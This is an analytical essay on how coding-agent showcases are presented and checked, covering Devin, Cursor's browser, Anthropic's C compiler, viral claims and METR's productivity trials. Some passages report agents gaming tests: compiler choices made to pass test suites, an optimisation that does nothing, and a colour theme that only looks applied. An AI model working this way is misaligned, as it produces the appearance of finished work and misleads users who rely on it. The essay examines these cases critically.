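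For standard features, naming a familiar product is an efficient way to specify what you want. "Make the basket work like Amazon's" settles dozens of decisions in a few words, and human developers use the same shorthand. A demonstration in which a model builds a good standard booking form is therefore decent evidence that the model can help someone who needs one.

But most businesses need standard software with some exceptions. A shop might sell cheese by weight, give restaurants 30 days to pay, and refuse to deliver to islands in summer. Like the five requirements for the space shooter, these exceptions rule out many programs that would otherwise be good, and a demonstration of an ordinary shop doesn't test any of them. A presenter could test such exceptions with little effort by taking a familiar product, changing a few rules that a version reproduced from memory would get wrong, and publishing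 the list of changes before running the prompt. Viewers could then check the result against both the list and their memory of the original.

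## Large showcase projects and what checks of them found

Outsiders can rarely afford to repeat a large showcase, so they inspect the finished product or try the same agent on their own work. They have done this with several well-known projects, and the results rarely supported either the enthusiasts or the sceptics.

### Devin's freelance job

In March 2024 a startup called Cognition announced its coding agent, Devin, in a post titled *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer* (Wu, 2024). Wu wrote that the company had tried "giving Devin real jobs on Upwork", a website where clients hire freelancers, "and it could do those too". In the accompanying video, Devin wrote and debugged code to run an image-recognition model, then compiled a report on the results.

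Wu also reported that Devin resolved 13.86% of the issues in a random quarter of SWE-bench, the larger collection from which SWE-bench Verified was drawn. The best earlier system working unaided had resolved 1.96%. Devin's result was a big improvement, but Gergely pointed out that month in *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs* that it still failed on about six issues out of seven. Cognition had put Devin behind a waiting list, so most people could judge it only from videos and the accounts of those with early access.

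In April, Carl Brown, a software engineer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the Upwork video in detail with the client's original request. According to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, the client wanted detailed instructions for running the model on a rented Amazon server. Cognition had given Devin only the first sentence of the request, which mentioned running the model, and told it to figure out the rest, so Devin never attempted the work the client was offering to pay for.

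The debugging was also less than it seemed. Devin did find and fix an error, but in a file that it had written itself and that the client's project didn't contain. Devin's work stretched over many hours, while Brown did what the client had actually asked for in about 30 minutes. Another critic noticed the words "road damage" in the search box, which suggests that Cognition had looked for a particular kind of job. (80 Level adds, fairly enough, that companies usually pick their examples for promotional videos.)

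Brown called the company's promise that viewers would watch Devin get paid "just a lie", but Tangermann's *The “First AI Software Engineer” Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks* also quotes him calling what Devin did "kind of impressive". Both judgments can hold, because the video gave no evidence that Devin could complete a freelancer's job but was decent evidence that it could set up an unfamiliar project, run it, and keep repairing its own mistakes for hours. Few systems could do that in early 2024.

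Cognition opened Devin to paying customers in December 2024, so outsiders could test it themselves instead of judging it from a video. Husain, Flath and Whitaker (2025) report in *Thoughts On A Month With Devin* that their team at the research lab Answer.AI gave it 20 tasks from their own work. Devin failed at 14, succeeded at three, and had inconclusive results on the other three. With so few tasks, the observed 15% success rate is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 5% to 36%.

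The testers published a table of every task with its outcome and a note on what happened, so readers can regroup the results. Devin succeeded at two of the eight new projects, one of the three research tasks, none of the four tasks that involved analysing existing code, and none of the five that involved changing it.

Devin completed the team's first two tasks. It moved data from a Notion database into a Google spreadsheet, and built a tracker for the historical positions of Jupiter and Saturn for someone instructing it from a phone. An honest review based on those two tasks alone could have been enthusiastic. The team couldn't find any pattern that predicted which later tasks would succeed. In one failed task, Devin made a colour theme for a web page that looked right in the browser. When the user tried to modify the theme, they found that it had no effect and the colours on screen were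 the defaults.

The choice of tasks probably made Devin look somewhat worse than other tasks would have. Three of the five changes to existing projects involved nbdev, a tool central to Answer.AI's own work that Devin never learned to use properly. Another task was impossible because the hosting service didn't support what the team wanted. The team counted it as inconclusive, although Devin had spent more than a day on it without noticing the problem. But a second trial had similar results. In *Testing Devin* (2024), a developer at Liquid AI spent $212 trying Devin on ten tasks for the company's chat application, and it fully succeeded only at the simplest. By the following April, the same developer was also paying for Devin on personal projects and comparing it to a handful of interns, but still complained that it failed whenever a task got slightly complicated.

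In December 2026, Cognition (2026) reported annualized revenue of more than $1.4 billion and said that the number of Devin's pull requests merged each day had risen 95% since September. The Information's *Inside Cognition’s Booming Growth, High Cash Burn* also described heavy spending. Answer.AI's three successes in 20 fairly described the product in that first winter but would be badly misleading about Devin today.

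### Cursor's browser

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in agents, presented a far larger project on January 14, 2026. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Lin wrote that hundreds of agents had spent close to a week building a web browser from scratch, writing over a million lines of code. Planning agents created tasks, worker agents carried them out, and a judge agent decided at the end of each cycle whether to continue. Lin linked to the code of the browser, called FastRender, and included a short video of it, but didn't say whether or how readers could run it.

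Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, wrote on X that the agents had built a browser that "kind of works" after running for a week without human intervention (Goldman, 2026, *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI*). The post drew more than six million views. Truell was modest about the browser's quality, but he told readers that it worked, which Lin's article had only implied. Anyone who read both would naturally assume that Lin had linked to the code of a working browser.

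Two days later, a developer who writes as embedding-shapes tried to compile that code, or translate it into a program a computer can run. *Cursor's latest "browser experiment" implied success without evidence* (embedding-shapes, 2026) reported that the attempt stopped with 34 errors. The developer then tried the last 100 commits, or saved versions, and couldn't find one that compiled cleanly. Cursor's own automatic checks were also failing, and the company had neither provided build instructions nor marked any version as known to work. embedding-shapes suggested that any announced browser should at least compile and display a trivial web page, and didn't expect a rival to Chrome.

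These findings were correct, but embedding-shapes went beyond them by suggesting that the browser had never compiled and that the agents had never run the compiler. A week later, Willison published an interview, *Wilson Lin on FastRender* (2026), in which Lin explained the broken versions. He had deliberately let the agents save code with small errors, because thousands of agents would otherwise have had to wait for one another. Other agents usually fixed each error a few commits later, so the number of errors stayed roughly stable.

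The project had nearly 30,000 commits in total. At the peak, about 2,000 agents were making thousands of commits an hour, so 100 commits could represent just a few minutes of work. If new errors appear as fast as agents fix old ones, a tester may find every recent version broken even though no single error lasts long, so Lin's explanation and the critic's result can both be true. Tolerating short-lived errors is reasonable in an experiment, but before announcing a browser, Cursor could have stopped the agents, repaired one version and told readers which one it was.

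Cursor did something like this within days. By January 19 the project had build instructions. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Willison, 2026) reports that Willison followed them on a Mac and got a working browser window. Google's home page looked mostly correct, except for some badly styled buttons and a huge plus sign near one of them. Willison's own blog was readable, but a closing quotation mark was wrongly repeated. The name on the browser tab was garbled. Willison was still very impressed, because he had predicted that a browser built mostly by AI would arrive in 2029. He had built a later version than the one Cursor announced, so his success doesn't show that the original could run.

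People also disputed whether the agents had really built the browser "from scratch", because they had used existing components. Two of these, Skia for drawing graphics and HarfBuzz for arranging letters, were obvious choices in Willison's view, and Chrome uses both. Taffy is harder to defend. It works out where things go on the page under two of the main modern layout systems, and that is a large part of what a browser engine is for. An agent had also added QuickJS, an existing engine for running JavaScript, the language that makes web pages interactive. It apparently did so because other agents hadn't finished the project's own engine and it didn't want to wait. (In the version Lin demonstrated, the agents had switched JavaScript off anyway.)

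Lin replied that the agents had chosen these components themselves, that he had never told them what they had to write, and that he was removing Taffy in a new experiment. Using existing components made "from scratch" an overstatement, but the agents had done more than put a new window around an existing browser engine. Willison took the odd rendering faults as evidence of this, since a mature engine wouldn't have produced them.

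Truell's phrase "without human intervention" was accurate for the week-long run. Lin told Willison that nobody could steer the agents once they had started, only stop them. But the run was part of a research project of about three weeks, which grew out of a personal project from November. Lin also wrote that getting the agents to cooperate had taken extensive experimentation with their prompts, and that the prompts mattered more than the model or the harness. A user who ran the same number of agents with only the prompt "build a browser" probably wouldn't get the same result.

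Lin's article also described two projects that were closer to ordinary paid work and received much less attention. In one, agents spent over three weeks moving Cursor's own product from one web framework to another, adding 266,000 lines and removing 193,000. The result passed the company's early checks but still needed careful review. In the other, an agent made video rendering 25 times faster, and Cursor had already merged the code. These projects may be better evidence of commercial usefulness than the browser, but outsiders couldn't check either because Cursor's product code was private.

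### The critic's own browser

Embedding-shapes was annoyed enough by the affair to build a browser too, working with one Codex agent for three days. *One Human + One Agent = One Browser From Scratch* (Willison, 2026) describes the result. The browser is about 20,000 lines of Rust, the programming language that Cursor's agents had also used. It uses no outside Rust libraries, although it leaves the drawing of text and images to the operating system. Willison downloaded the program, which is about one megabyte, and used it to open his blog. One image was missing, but everything else was in the right place.

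By then FastRender had grown to about 1.6 million lines, 80 times as many as the smaller browser. Nobody tested the two on the same large set of web pages, so FastRender may well handle many things that the smaller one can't. But on the page that Willison opened in both, the extra 1.58 million lines had no obvious benefit. A line count is very poor evidence of what a program can do. Agents write code so easily that a high count may only mean nobody told them to keep it short.

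The smaller browser doesn't replicate Cursor's experiment, because a skilled engineer guided the agent throughout. Lin was studying whether a large group of agents could work for a week without guidance, and the browser was just a convenient task for them. For someone who wants a browser, the guided approach looks much more efficient. People who think coding agents are all hype can't easily cite embedding-shapes for support, because the developer who had shown that Cursor's announced code didn't compile then produced, within two weeks, some of the best evidence that an agent can help build a browser.

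### Anthropic's C compiler

Anthropic disclosed much more about its best-known showcase of early 2026. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how Carlini set 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a compiler for the C programming language. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the agents wrote about 100,000 lines of Rust, at a cost of just under $20,000. The compiler could build a working Linux kernel (the core of the Linux operating system, written mostly in C) for three families of processor, as well as several widely used databases and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most of the suites Carlini tried.

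He hadn't written the compiler's code, but he had worked hard on the instructions, tests and other feedback for the agents that did. He told them to leave detailed notes on their progress for later sessions. Most of his effort went into the tests and feedback, since agents that run unattended will solve the wrong problem if the tests are wrong. He collected existing high-quality test suites for C compilers, watched for the agents' mistakes, and designed new tests to catch them. Near the end, the agents often broke old features while adding new ones, so he added automatic checks to block such changes.

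*Investigating an LLM generated C compiler* (Shape of Code, 2026), Derek Jones's review of Claude's compiler, uses a rough calculation to show why good tests make such a difference. Jones has written several commercial compilers and a sentence-by-sentence analysis of the C standard. Claude's compiler has 351 files. If an agent gets each file right 90% of the time, independently of the others, the chance of getting them all right in one go is 0.9³⁵¹, or practically zero. The agent could instead build the compiler in 32 parts of about 11 files each and test every part separately. The chance of getting one part right is 0.9¹¹, or about 31%, so 13 attempts will produce at least one correct version more than 99% of the time. The chance that all 32 parts end up correct is then almost 80%.

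In reality, agents repair faulty code instead of starting again, and the files aren't independent. But the calculation shows how an agent that makes frequent mistakes can finish a large program, provided it has a reliable way to check which attempts are correct.

The Linux kernel caused a different problem. A test suite contains many separate tests, so each agent could work on a different failure. The kernel is effectively one large test, and all 16 agents kept hitting the same bug and overwriting one another's fixes. Carlini solved this by writing a program that compiled a random majority of the kernel's files with GCC, a mature C compiler, and the rest with Claude's compiler. If the resulting kernel worked, the fault wasn't in Claude's share of the files. If it failed, the program could recompile some of those files with GCC and test again.

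If exactly one file in 1,000 is faulty, halving the number of suspect files each time finds it in about ten attempts. Because each agent received a different random selection, they could work on different bugs at once. Carlini then needed another technique for pairs of files that worked separately but failed together.

Very few software projects have decades of ready-made tests and a correct competitor to compare against, as the compiler did. A new invoicing system has no reference version, and neither does a block game with its owner's particular rules for water. The compiler is therefore strong evidence of what agents could do in early 2026 when a computer could check almost all of the work, but weaker evidence for work where a person must decide what "correct" means.

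Carlini listed the compiler's main faults in the same article. It couldn't produce small enough code for an early stage of starting Linux on ordinary PC processors. Its output was over 60 kilobytes, and Linux's limit is 32, so it used GCC for this stage. Its assembler and linker, the tools that turn a compiler's output into a finished program, still had bugs, and Carlini had used GCC's versions in the demonstration video. It couldn't compile some projects. Even with all optimisations on, the programs it produced were less efficient than GCC's with them all off. Carlini had tried hard to fix several of these problems but didn't fully succeed, because new features and bug fixes kept breaking things that used to work.

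Two compiler specialists then examined the code. Chris Lattner, who created the widely used compiler system LLVM, had access to its full history as well as the final version. In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026) considered the compiler real progress and compared it to what a strong team of undergraduates might build early in a project, but he found nothing new in its design. He thought the agents had made some choices to pass the tests rather than to solve the general problem, so the compiler would do much worse on programs unlike those in its test suite. The project's list of reported bugs seemed to him to confirm this.

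Jones tried unusual features of C, using examples from his book, and the compiler handled many of them. It did much worse at rejecting invalid programs. For example, it accepted arithmetic on whole data structures, which C forbids, and two variables with the same name in the same scope. Jones blames the training data, since most published C code is valid and gives a model few examples of errors that a compiler should catch. A compiler can compile Linux correctly without catching any of these errors, because the kernel's code is already valid. But programmers often make them and rely on the compiler to report them.

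He also found code for a standard optimisation that avoids calculating the same thing twice, but it had no effect in the few tests he ran. Someone reading the source would have assumed the optimisation worked, and an ordinary test suite would have missed the problem because an unoptimised program still gives the right answer.

Accounts of where the code came from differ somewhat. Carlini called the project a clean-room implementation, meaning that the agents had no internet access while they worked. Lattner replied that the model had clearly learned from GCC and LLVM during training and had in effect translated large parts of them into Rust. He didn't object to this, since he had learned from GCC himself when he built a C compiler. Jones also suspected copying, but he searched for some of the code's comments and found no matches elsewhere. His result is compatible with Lattner's account,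 because a translation needn't preserve comments. As with SWE-bench Verified, a model can retain much of a solution from training even when it can't look it up.

### What outsiders needed in order to check

Outsiders found most of these faults because they had the code. Without it, Jones couldn't have discovered an optimisation that did nothing, and nobody would have known that Cursor's agents had relied on Taffy. For Devin's Upwork job, Brown had only the video and the client's request. He learned a lot from them, but he couldn't run Devin's program on new images to test how well it worked.

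Build instructions matter because a build can fail through the tester's own mistake, such as using the wrong version of Rust or missing a component, and this is hard to rule out without instructions. The presenter should also identify one fixed version and describe what it can do. Otherwise, one person may test a broken version and another a working one, and they will disagree about what the agents achieved. Even Carlini planned to let Claude keep changing the compiler after the announcement, so reviewers who downloaded the latest version weeks later may have had a slightly different program from the one he described.

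Lin reported that Cursor's agents had used trillions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, but he gave no price. Carlini's figure of just under $20,000 is more useful to someone deciding whether to try a similar project, but it covers only the model's usage in the successful attempt. It leaves out Carlini's own time and his attempts with earlier Claude models, the first of which could barely produce a working compiler.

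Human involvement is harder to report, because phrases like "no human help" can mean that nobody typed anything during the run, that nobody wrote any of the code, or that nobody with expertise shaped the work beforehand. The last of these wasn't true of either FastRender or the compiler. Carlini's description of his tests is unusually informative, but he didn't publish all the prompts, so it's unclear how detailed his instructions were. Jones, in *An LLM generated C compiler*, suspects that the prompts contained a lot of detailed instructions from somebody who knew compilers well. Carlini wrote that he had specified some aspects of the design, but not in any detail how to implement them.

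Publishing a list of known faults also changes how people react to them. Carlini disclosed that he had used parts of GCC in his demonstration video, which would have looked like cheating if a critic had discovered it a week later. Because he had disclosed it, reviewers could look for problems he didn't know about. Lin, by contrast, explained Taffy in an interview after the announcement had already drawn millions of views.

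Viewers need almost none of this to check a few kinds of result. In September 2026, Eric Lu, an engineer at Cognition, announced that he had factored RSA-260, a 260-digit number from a famous set of mathematical challenges, using software developed and run with Devin. It was the largest number in the set that anyone had publicly factored. Finding the two factors takes an enormous amount of computation, but anyone who has them can multiply them in a fraction of a second and see that the answer is right. Readers still have to rely on Cognition for how much of the software Devin wrote and how closely Lu guided it, because the multiplication only confirms the factors.

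## How commentary turns a demonstration into an expectation

Millions of people saw the announcement of Cursor's browser, but probably few of them tried to compile it. Most people learn about a demonstration from a post or a headline, often by someone who hasn't tried it either, and the claim tends to grow as people repeat it. They may describe a prototype as a product, or success at one task as success at coding in general. These changes are easiest to trace when the original wording is available, as it is for a post that a Google engineer wrote in January 2026.

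### A year's work in an hour

Jaana Dogan is a principal engineer at Google, responsible for the interface that programmers use to access the company's Gemini models. On January 3, 2026, she wrote on X that Google had been trying since the previous year to build "distributed agent orchestrators", systems that coordinate several AI agents, and that not everyone there agreed on the options. She said she gave Claude Code a description of the problem and "it generated what we built last year in an hour". The post drew 5.4 million views within hours, according to PPC Land (2026).

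Dogan soon qualified this in replies that Willison (2026) quotes. She explained that her prompt was three paragraphs long and contained no real details, because she couldn't share anything proprietary. She had been building "a toy version" on top of existing ideas to evaluate the tool. The next day she added that Google had built several versions during the year, with no clear winner, and that an agent prompted with the best surviving ideas could produce a decent toy version in about an hour. She called it "a useful starting point" but wrote that it wasn't ready for real use.

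Google's engineers spent the year finding out which designs were worth building, while Claude Code spent an hour building a rough version of one of them. Suppose, for illustration, that the year's work took 2,000 hours, 80 of which went into a first rough version of the best design. An agent that builds that version in one hour is 80 times as fast at that part, but the whole project still takes 1,921 hours, a saving of about 4%. Anyone who reads the post as "a year's work in an hour" will think the agent is 2,000 times as fast. The real saving could be well above 4%, though, because a team that can get a rough version of any design in an hour can try ten designs rather than debate which to build.

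It's unclear how much of the design came from Claude Code. In a reply that PPC Land quotes, Dogan wrote that she already knew the ideal pattern but that the agent came up with it "without instructions". Her longer clarification, however, refers to agents prompted with the best ideas from a year of work. Only the text of her three-paragraph prompt could show how much of the design she had supplied.

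Dogan could judge the result unusually well because she knew the problem and had seen her colleagues' attempts at it. She also had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic, which competes with her employer, Google. Her surprise is therefore better evidence than the same reaction from a company selling the tool. Another engineer, Gene Sobolev, told her that he had worked on a system for three years and then reproduced it in a couple of hours, which he thought was possible only because of those three years.

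Most of the coverage included her caveats, but rarely where a hurried reader would see them. The Decoder's *Google engineer says Claude Code built in one hour* (2026) put the clarification at the top of the article but left the headline unchanged. The headline of Storyboard18's *One year of Google's work done in an hour by Claude Code* (2026) described one prototype as a year of the company's work, while the line below it mentioned a "simplified version" of the problem. Rahul M's *'This Isn't Funny'* (2026) extended the year to "over a year". PPC Land opened by saying that Claude Code had reproduced a complex architecture that took a full year to build, and introduced the word "toy" several paragraphs later.

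The claim changed more as other people repeated it. Rohan Paul, an AI engineer with a following on X, wrote that "Claude Code matched 1 year of team output in 1 hour". SlashGear's *Google Programmer Claims AI Solved A Problem* started from Paul's post, presented Dogan's original words as a comment on it, and stated that the tool had replicated her team's work in a tiny fraction of the time. This equated a toy with everything the team had made. Paul had also mentioned a forecast by Anthropic's chief executive that AI would soon write nearly all code, so a reader could easily take Dogan's experiment as confirmation of it.

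By October 2026 there were much better-documented projects to discuss. In *Anthropic's Scion*, Newman (2026) describes how Anthropic rebuilt the system that stores its program code, which he calls a four-year project done in five months. He contrasts it with the "breathless reports of miracles accomplished overnight" that fill his Twitter feed. If the four-year estimate is fair, the work went almost ten times as fast as it otherwise would have. That is a very large speedup, but it is about one two-hundredth of the speedup implied by "a year in an hour".

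### From one founder's apps to every office job

A month after Dogan wrote about a single task in her own field, Matt Shumer used his experience of building apps to predict the future of nearly all office work. Shumer runs OthersideAI, which makes the AI writing tool HyperWrite. His essay "Something Big Is Happening" had 73 million views on X within about two days, although the interviewer in *Guy Who Wrote Viral AI Post Wasn't Trying to Scare You* (2026) warned that X's figures aren't always reliable. Shumer said he originally wrote the essay for his parents.

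Shumer's main evidence was an account of his own working day. In *Something big is happening in AI* (2026), the shortened version that Fortune published, he wrote that he describes an app to an AI agent in plain English and leaves his computer for four hours. By his account, the agent writes tens of thousands of lines of code, opens the app, clicks through it and fixes the problems it finds. When he then tests the app, he wrote, "it's usually perfect".

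Shumer didn't name the apps or say how many he had tried. "Usually" could mean 60% of the time or 95%, and a reader who wants to rely on such an app needs to know which. Someone who builds apps for a living can tell whether a new one does what he intended, but Shumer didn't explain how he checked that the code was secure or easy to extend.

He was less able to judge other professions. For law, he relied mostly on the managing partner of a large firm, who told him that using AI was like having a team of associates. Yet he told readers in law, finance, medicine, accounting and several other fields that they were about to go through what programmers had. In the interview two days later, he described AI's abilities as more uneven, saying a model might be at "level 50" in code but only level 20 in law. The levels are only illustrative, but such a model would write good apps and mediocre contracts.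 Readers could easily miss that possibility in an essay that calls AI "a general substitute for cognitive work".

The full essay also cited METR's time horizons. SeanZoR (2026), in *Something Big Is Happening*, paraphrases it as saying that Claude Opus 4.5 "completed tasks requiring nearly five hours of human expert time". Marcus, in *About that Matt Shumer post that has nearly 50 million views*, objected that Shumer hadn't mentioned that METR's criterion is success only half the time.

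Shumer stood to gain from the attention. He sells an AI product and invests in AI companies, and the essay advised people to follow him on X to learn which model was currently best. He mentioned his startup and investments near the beginning, and Fortune described his company in a closing note. Critics quoted in Mediaite's *Glorified Ad or Grave Warning?* still called the essay a barely disguised advertisement. In *#256*, the newsletter writer Nahman, who had never heard of him, asked how he would benefit if people took his advice, and pointed out that publishers used to settle such questions before giving an idea this much visibility. She also thought he was probably right about some things. His financial interest is a reason to want more evidence, but people who make their living from coding agents are also among those who use them most.

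The Washington Post columnist Megan McArdle defended the essay, arguing that if AI-generated text could persuade so many people, those people should expect AI to be more disruptive. This gives the model too much credit. Shumer told his interviewer that he had fed it articles he agreed with, spent over an hour answering its first round of questions, and then repeated the process. In any case, a persuasive essay is not evidence about whether the apps work.

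Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, called the essay "a masterpiece of hype". He pointed out that others had been unable to replicate the claims Shumer had made earlier about his own model. But Marcus agreed that something had changed, and quoted a programmer friend who said that you could now give an agent a description, leave it to work, and sometimes get the right answer. As a counterexample to "usually perfect", he cited the journalist Kelsey Piper, whose agent had replaced her app's correct recordings of English sounds with subtly wrong ones. Her experience is a useful warning about what can go wrong, but it is a single episode, like Shumer's good Monday, and so is weak evidence of how often agents fail.

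Other critics accepted the least supported part of Shumer's essay. In *Something big is happening in AI*, Chilson and Frazier (2026) called his tone and conclusions irresponsible, because they want people to welcome AI and legislators to restrict it less. But they agreed that AI can complete complex tasks "at record speeds", and described it as "a genius coder in the pocket of anyone with a smartphone". Someone who read only their criticism would expect at least as much from a coding agent as someone who read the essay.

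### Ninety percent of the code

Executives' forecasts can raise expectations even without a demonstration. On March 10, 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave a public interview at the Council on Foreign Relations, which The Singju Post (2025) transcribed. He said that AI would be writing "90% of the code" in "three to six months" and might be writing "essentially all of the code" within a year. Michigan Public's *Tech CEOs say the era of 'code by AI' is here* (2025) and pvgomes's *Anthropic CEO predicted '90% of Code will be made by AI'* (2025) both quote the forecast, but readers can't tell from either quotation whose code he meant.

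Three days later, a photo caption in Fore's *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming* (2025) dropped both "might" and "essentially" from Amodei's forecast, so that it read as a claim that AI would be writing all code in a year. Rohan Paul's post about Dogan relied on a similar version, which SlashGear relayed as "all the world's code". Sceptics changed the forecast too. *Exactly Six Months Ago, the CEO of Anthropic Said* shortened the deadline for AI to write "essentially all" of the code from twelve months to three, although it was the 90% figure that it judged Amodei to have got wrong.

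If the forecast was about all code, it did not come true on schedule. In late August 2025, pvgomes wrote that AI was plainly not writing 90% of all code, but warned against concluding that AI can't program. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, considered the more generous reading that Amodei had meant only his own company. Seven months after the forecast, Redwood still doubted that the figure was true even there.

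Some teams did reach it soon afterwards. In *Engineering at AI Speed*, a 2025 talk at the QCon software conference in San Francisco, Wolff explained how the Claude Code team used its own tools to ship 90% of its production code. InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026) reported that at the same conference a year later, OpenAI's Brian Yang described building ChatGPT's advertising product with agents and no human-written code. Worldwide figures are much harder to find. METR (2026) put Claude Code's share of commits on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, at about 4% in early 2026, but this leaves out every other tool.

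Amodei could see unreleased models and how his own engineers used them, so his forecast deserved more weight than a guess. But he knew less about how programmers elsewhere worked, and his company sells the models. The following month, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta made a much narrower prediction, that AI would "probably" do "maybe half the development" on one project within the next year. Michigan Public reported both as examples of ambitious claims, and a reader could easily remember them as the same claim with different percentages.

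The share of code that AI writes is also a poor measure of the work it does. In an online discussion titled *Dario Amodei*, contributors disagreed about whether Amodei had meant lines of code, and one objected that a simple script can generate any number of lines. Suppose a programmer keeps writing 1,000 lines a week by hand but also has an agent add 9,000 lines of sample data and repetitive checks each week. AI then writes 90% of her code without reducing her work.

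Even if an agent writes code that a developer would otherwise have written, the time saved depends on how much of her week she spent writing it. If it was 30%, an agent that instantly writes nine-tenths of her code saves her 27% of the week, minus the time she spends explaining what she wants and checking the result. Wolff argued that writing code no longer held up the work on the Claude Code team. Yang's engineers at OpenAI wrote none of the code, but they still had to set up several layers of tests, confine the agents to isolated environments, and review the agents' pull requests in batches. Yang described the engineers as managers of agents.

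### What developers felt and what METR measured

Programmers who use agents every day can say how long a job took, but to say how much time they saved, they also have to guess how long it would have taken without AI. The developer iximiuz, for example, guessed that the profile page and dashboard would have taken at least a week by hand.

In the first half of 2025, METR tested such guesses with 16 developers who regularly contributed to large open-source projects (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). On average, the developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits, and the projects had about 1.1 million lines of code. METR paid them $150 an hour to work on real bug reports and feature requests they had chosen themselves.

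For each task, the developer first forecast how long it would take with AI and without it. METR then randomly assigned the task to either allow or forbid generative AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tools, or none, and most used the Cursor editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. Developers recorded their screens and reported how long each task took, including any changes that reviewers asked for. They had defined the tasks before the random assignment, so AI couldn't make them look more productive simply by producing longer code or splitting a job into more pieces.

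The researchers then calculated the percentage change in working time:

change = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1

The estimate adjusts for each task's difficulty using the developers' own forecasts. A change of −50% would mean tasks took half as long with AI.

Across 246 tasks averaging two hours each, AI increased working time by 19%. The developers had forecast a 24% reduction, and after the study they still believed AI had reduced their time by 20%. Outside experts' forecasts were less accurate. Economists predicted a 39% reduction and machine-learning experts 38%, although they knew the study's design and could earn up to $50 for an accurate answer.

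METR studied only 16 developers, so the size of the slowdown is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers' misjudgment is harder to dismiss, because they felt AI had saved them substantial time and even the low end of that interval is a slowdown. If they had posted honestly about how much time AI had saved them, their posts would have been wrong on average.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations for the result, partly by labelling 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence that five had contributed and evidence against six, while the other nine were unclear. Many of the likely factors were specific to this setting. The developers knew their projects extremely well, so an assistant from early 2025 probably had little to add. The researchers wrote that the result did not mean AI was useless in other work, or that later models would fail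 to speed up the same developers.

Earlier experiments had found that AI saved programmers a lot of time on artificial tasks. In one, programmers with AI were 56% faster at building a very basic web server. Becker and colleagues point out that most professional work is nothing like this, and that the models had probably seen many similar servers in training. Demonstrations in which a model builds a famous game from a single prompt have the same problem.

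The trial had its own selection problem. One participant explained in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that he hadn't submitted some important or daunting tasks because he didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. He had also left out large, open-ended new projects, where AI might have saved more time. He thought the result could well be valid for its time, but that citing it three months later would be a mistake.

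### The 2026 update

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, and published the results in February 2026. The developers worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects, including smaller and newer ones. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. The new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference. They also overlap so much that the gap between 18% and 4% could easily be chance.

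METR considers these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Many more developers than before refused to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Among those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One admitted avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand.

An experiment can greatly underestimate the time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks where it helps most. For example, a developer might have ten tasks. Eight take ten hours each, with or without AI, and the other two take 20 hours each by hand but only two hours each with AI. AI cuts the total from 120 hours to 84, a saving of 30%. If the developer withholds the two tasks where AI helps, the experiment will find no saving.

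METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made developers less willing to do tedious work by hand. Some didn't finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Others ran several agents at once, or did something else while an agent worked, and found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks developers were probably faster with AI by early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much. It is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and a return to giving every developer the same fixed tasks.

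A reanalysis suggests that developers have some idea of where AI helps, even if they are poor judges of how much. TFD (2026), in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, estimated an average speedup of 6% over the whole sample, but 12% on tasks that developers had expected to go substantially faster with AI. The developer who appeared to benefit most had a speedup of 25%. These figures come from the same data as METR's experiment, so they can't correct for the tasks that people withheld.

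Commentators kept repeating the 2025 result for much longer than the participant had advised. Fortune had retold the trial as a version of the tortoise and the hare, which made it memorable but attached a general moral to a study of 16 developers. Marcus cited METR's finding to dispute Shumer's account of agents that were about a year newer than the tools in the trial. On March 4, 2026, after METR had published its update, Dubach's *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* (2026) still listed the 19% slowdown first among its main points. Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower* (2026) describes discovering the February update only months later, although the original finding had been "all over the place".

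In April, Bowley (2026) warned readers in *METR's developer productivity research* about posts claiming that METR's update showed an 18% productivity boost from AI. These posts cited the estimate for ten returning developers without its interval, and left out both the lower estimate for the other 47 and METR's warning that the data was unreliable.

Bowley was right to object, but he overcorrected. He wrote that developers had become so reliant on AI that they wouldn't work without it. But 57 of them had agreed to work without it on some of their tasks, and METR thought the selection problems affected only a minority of developers and tasks. Moon (2026), in *METR Redesigns AI Productivity Study*, wrongly attributed the redesign to the gap between how fast developers felt and how fast they were. METR had already found that gap in the first trial and still ran the second with much the same design.

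## Tests in which an agent must keep extending its own code

METR's trials timed developers on separate tasks, so they can't show whether an agent that finishes one task quickly leaves the code in a good state for the next. For the demanding user with ten requests for her block game, the state of the code may matter more than the speed of any single change. The obvious test is to give an agent all ten requests in order and have it build on its own earlier code.

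The most detailed test of this kind comes from Orlanski, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *SlopCodeBench*. They wrote 36 programming problems by hand and split each into three to eight checkpoints, 196 in total. ("Slop" is slang for the bulky, low-quality code that people often complain about getting from models.)

### How a multi-session test works

At the first checkpoint, the agent gets an empty folder and a specification. It writes a program, and the session ends. The next session starts on a clean system with only that folder and a new request. The agent must work out from the code alone what it did before and why.

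If *xᵢ* is the request at checkpoint *i*, *yᵢ* is the folder afterwards, and π is the agent, then:

yᵢ = π(xᵢ, yᵢ₋₁)

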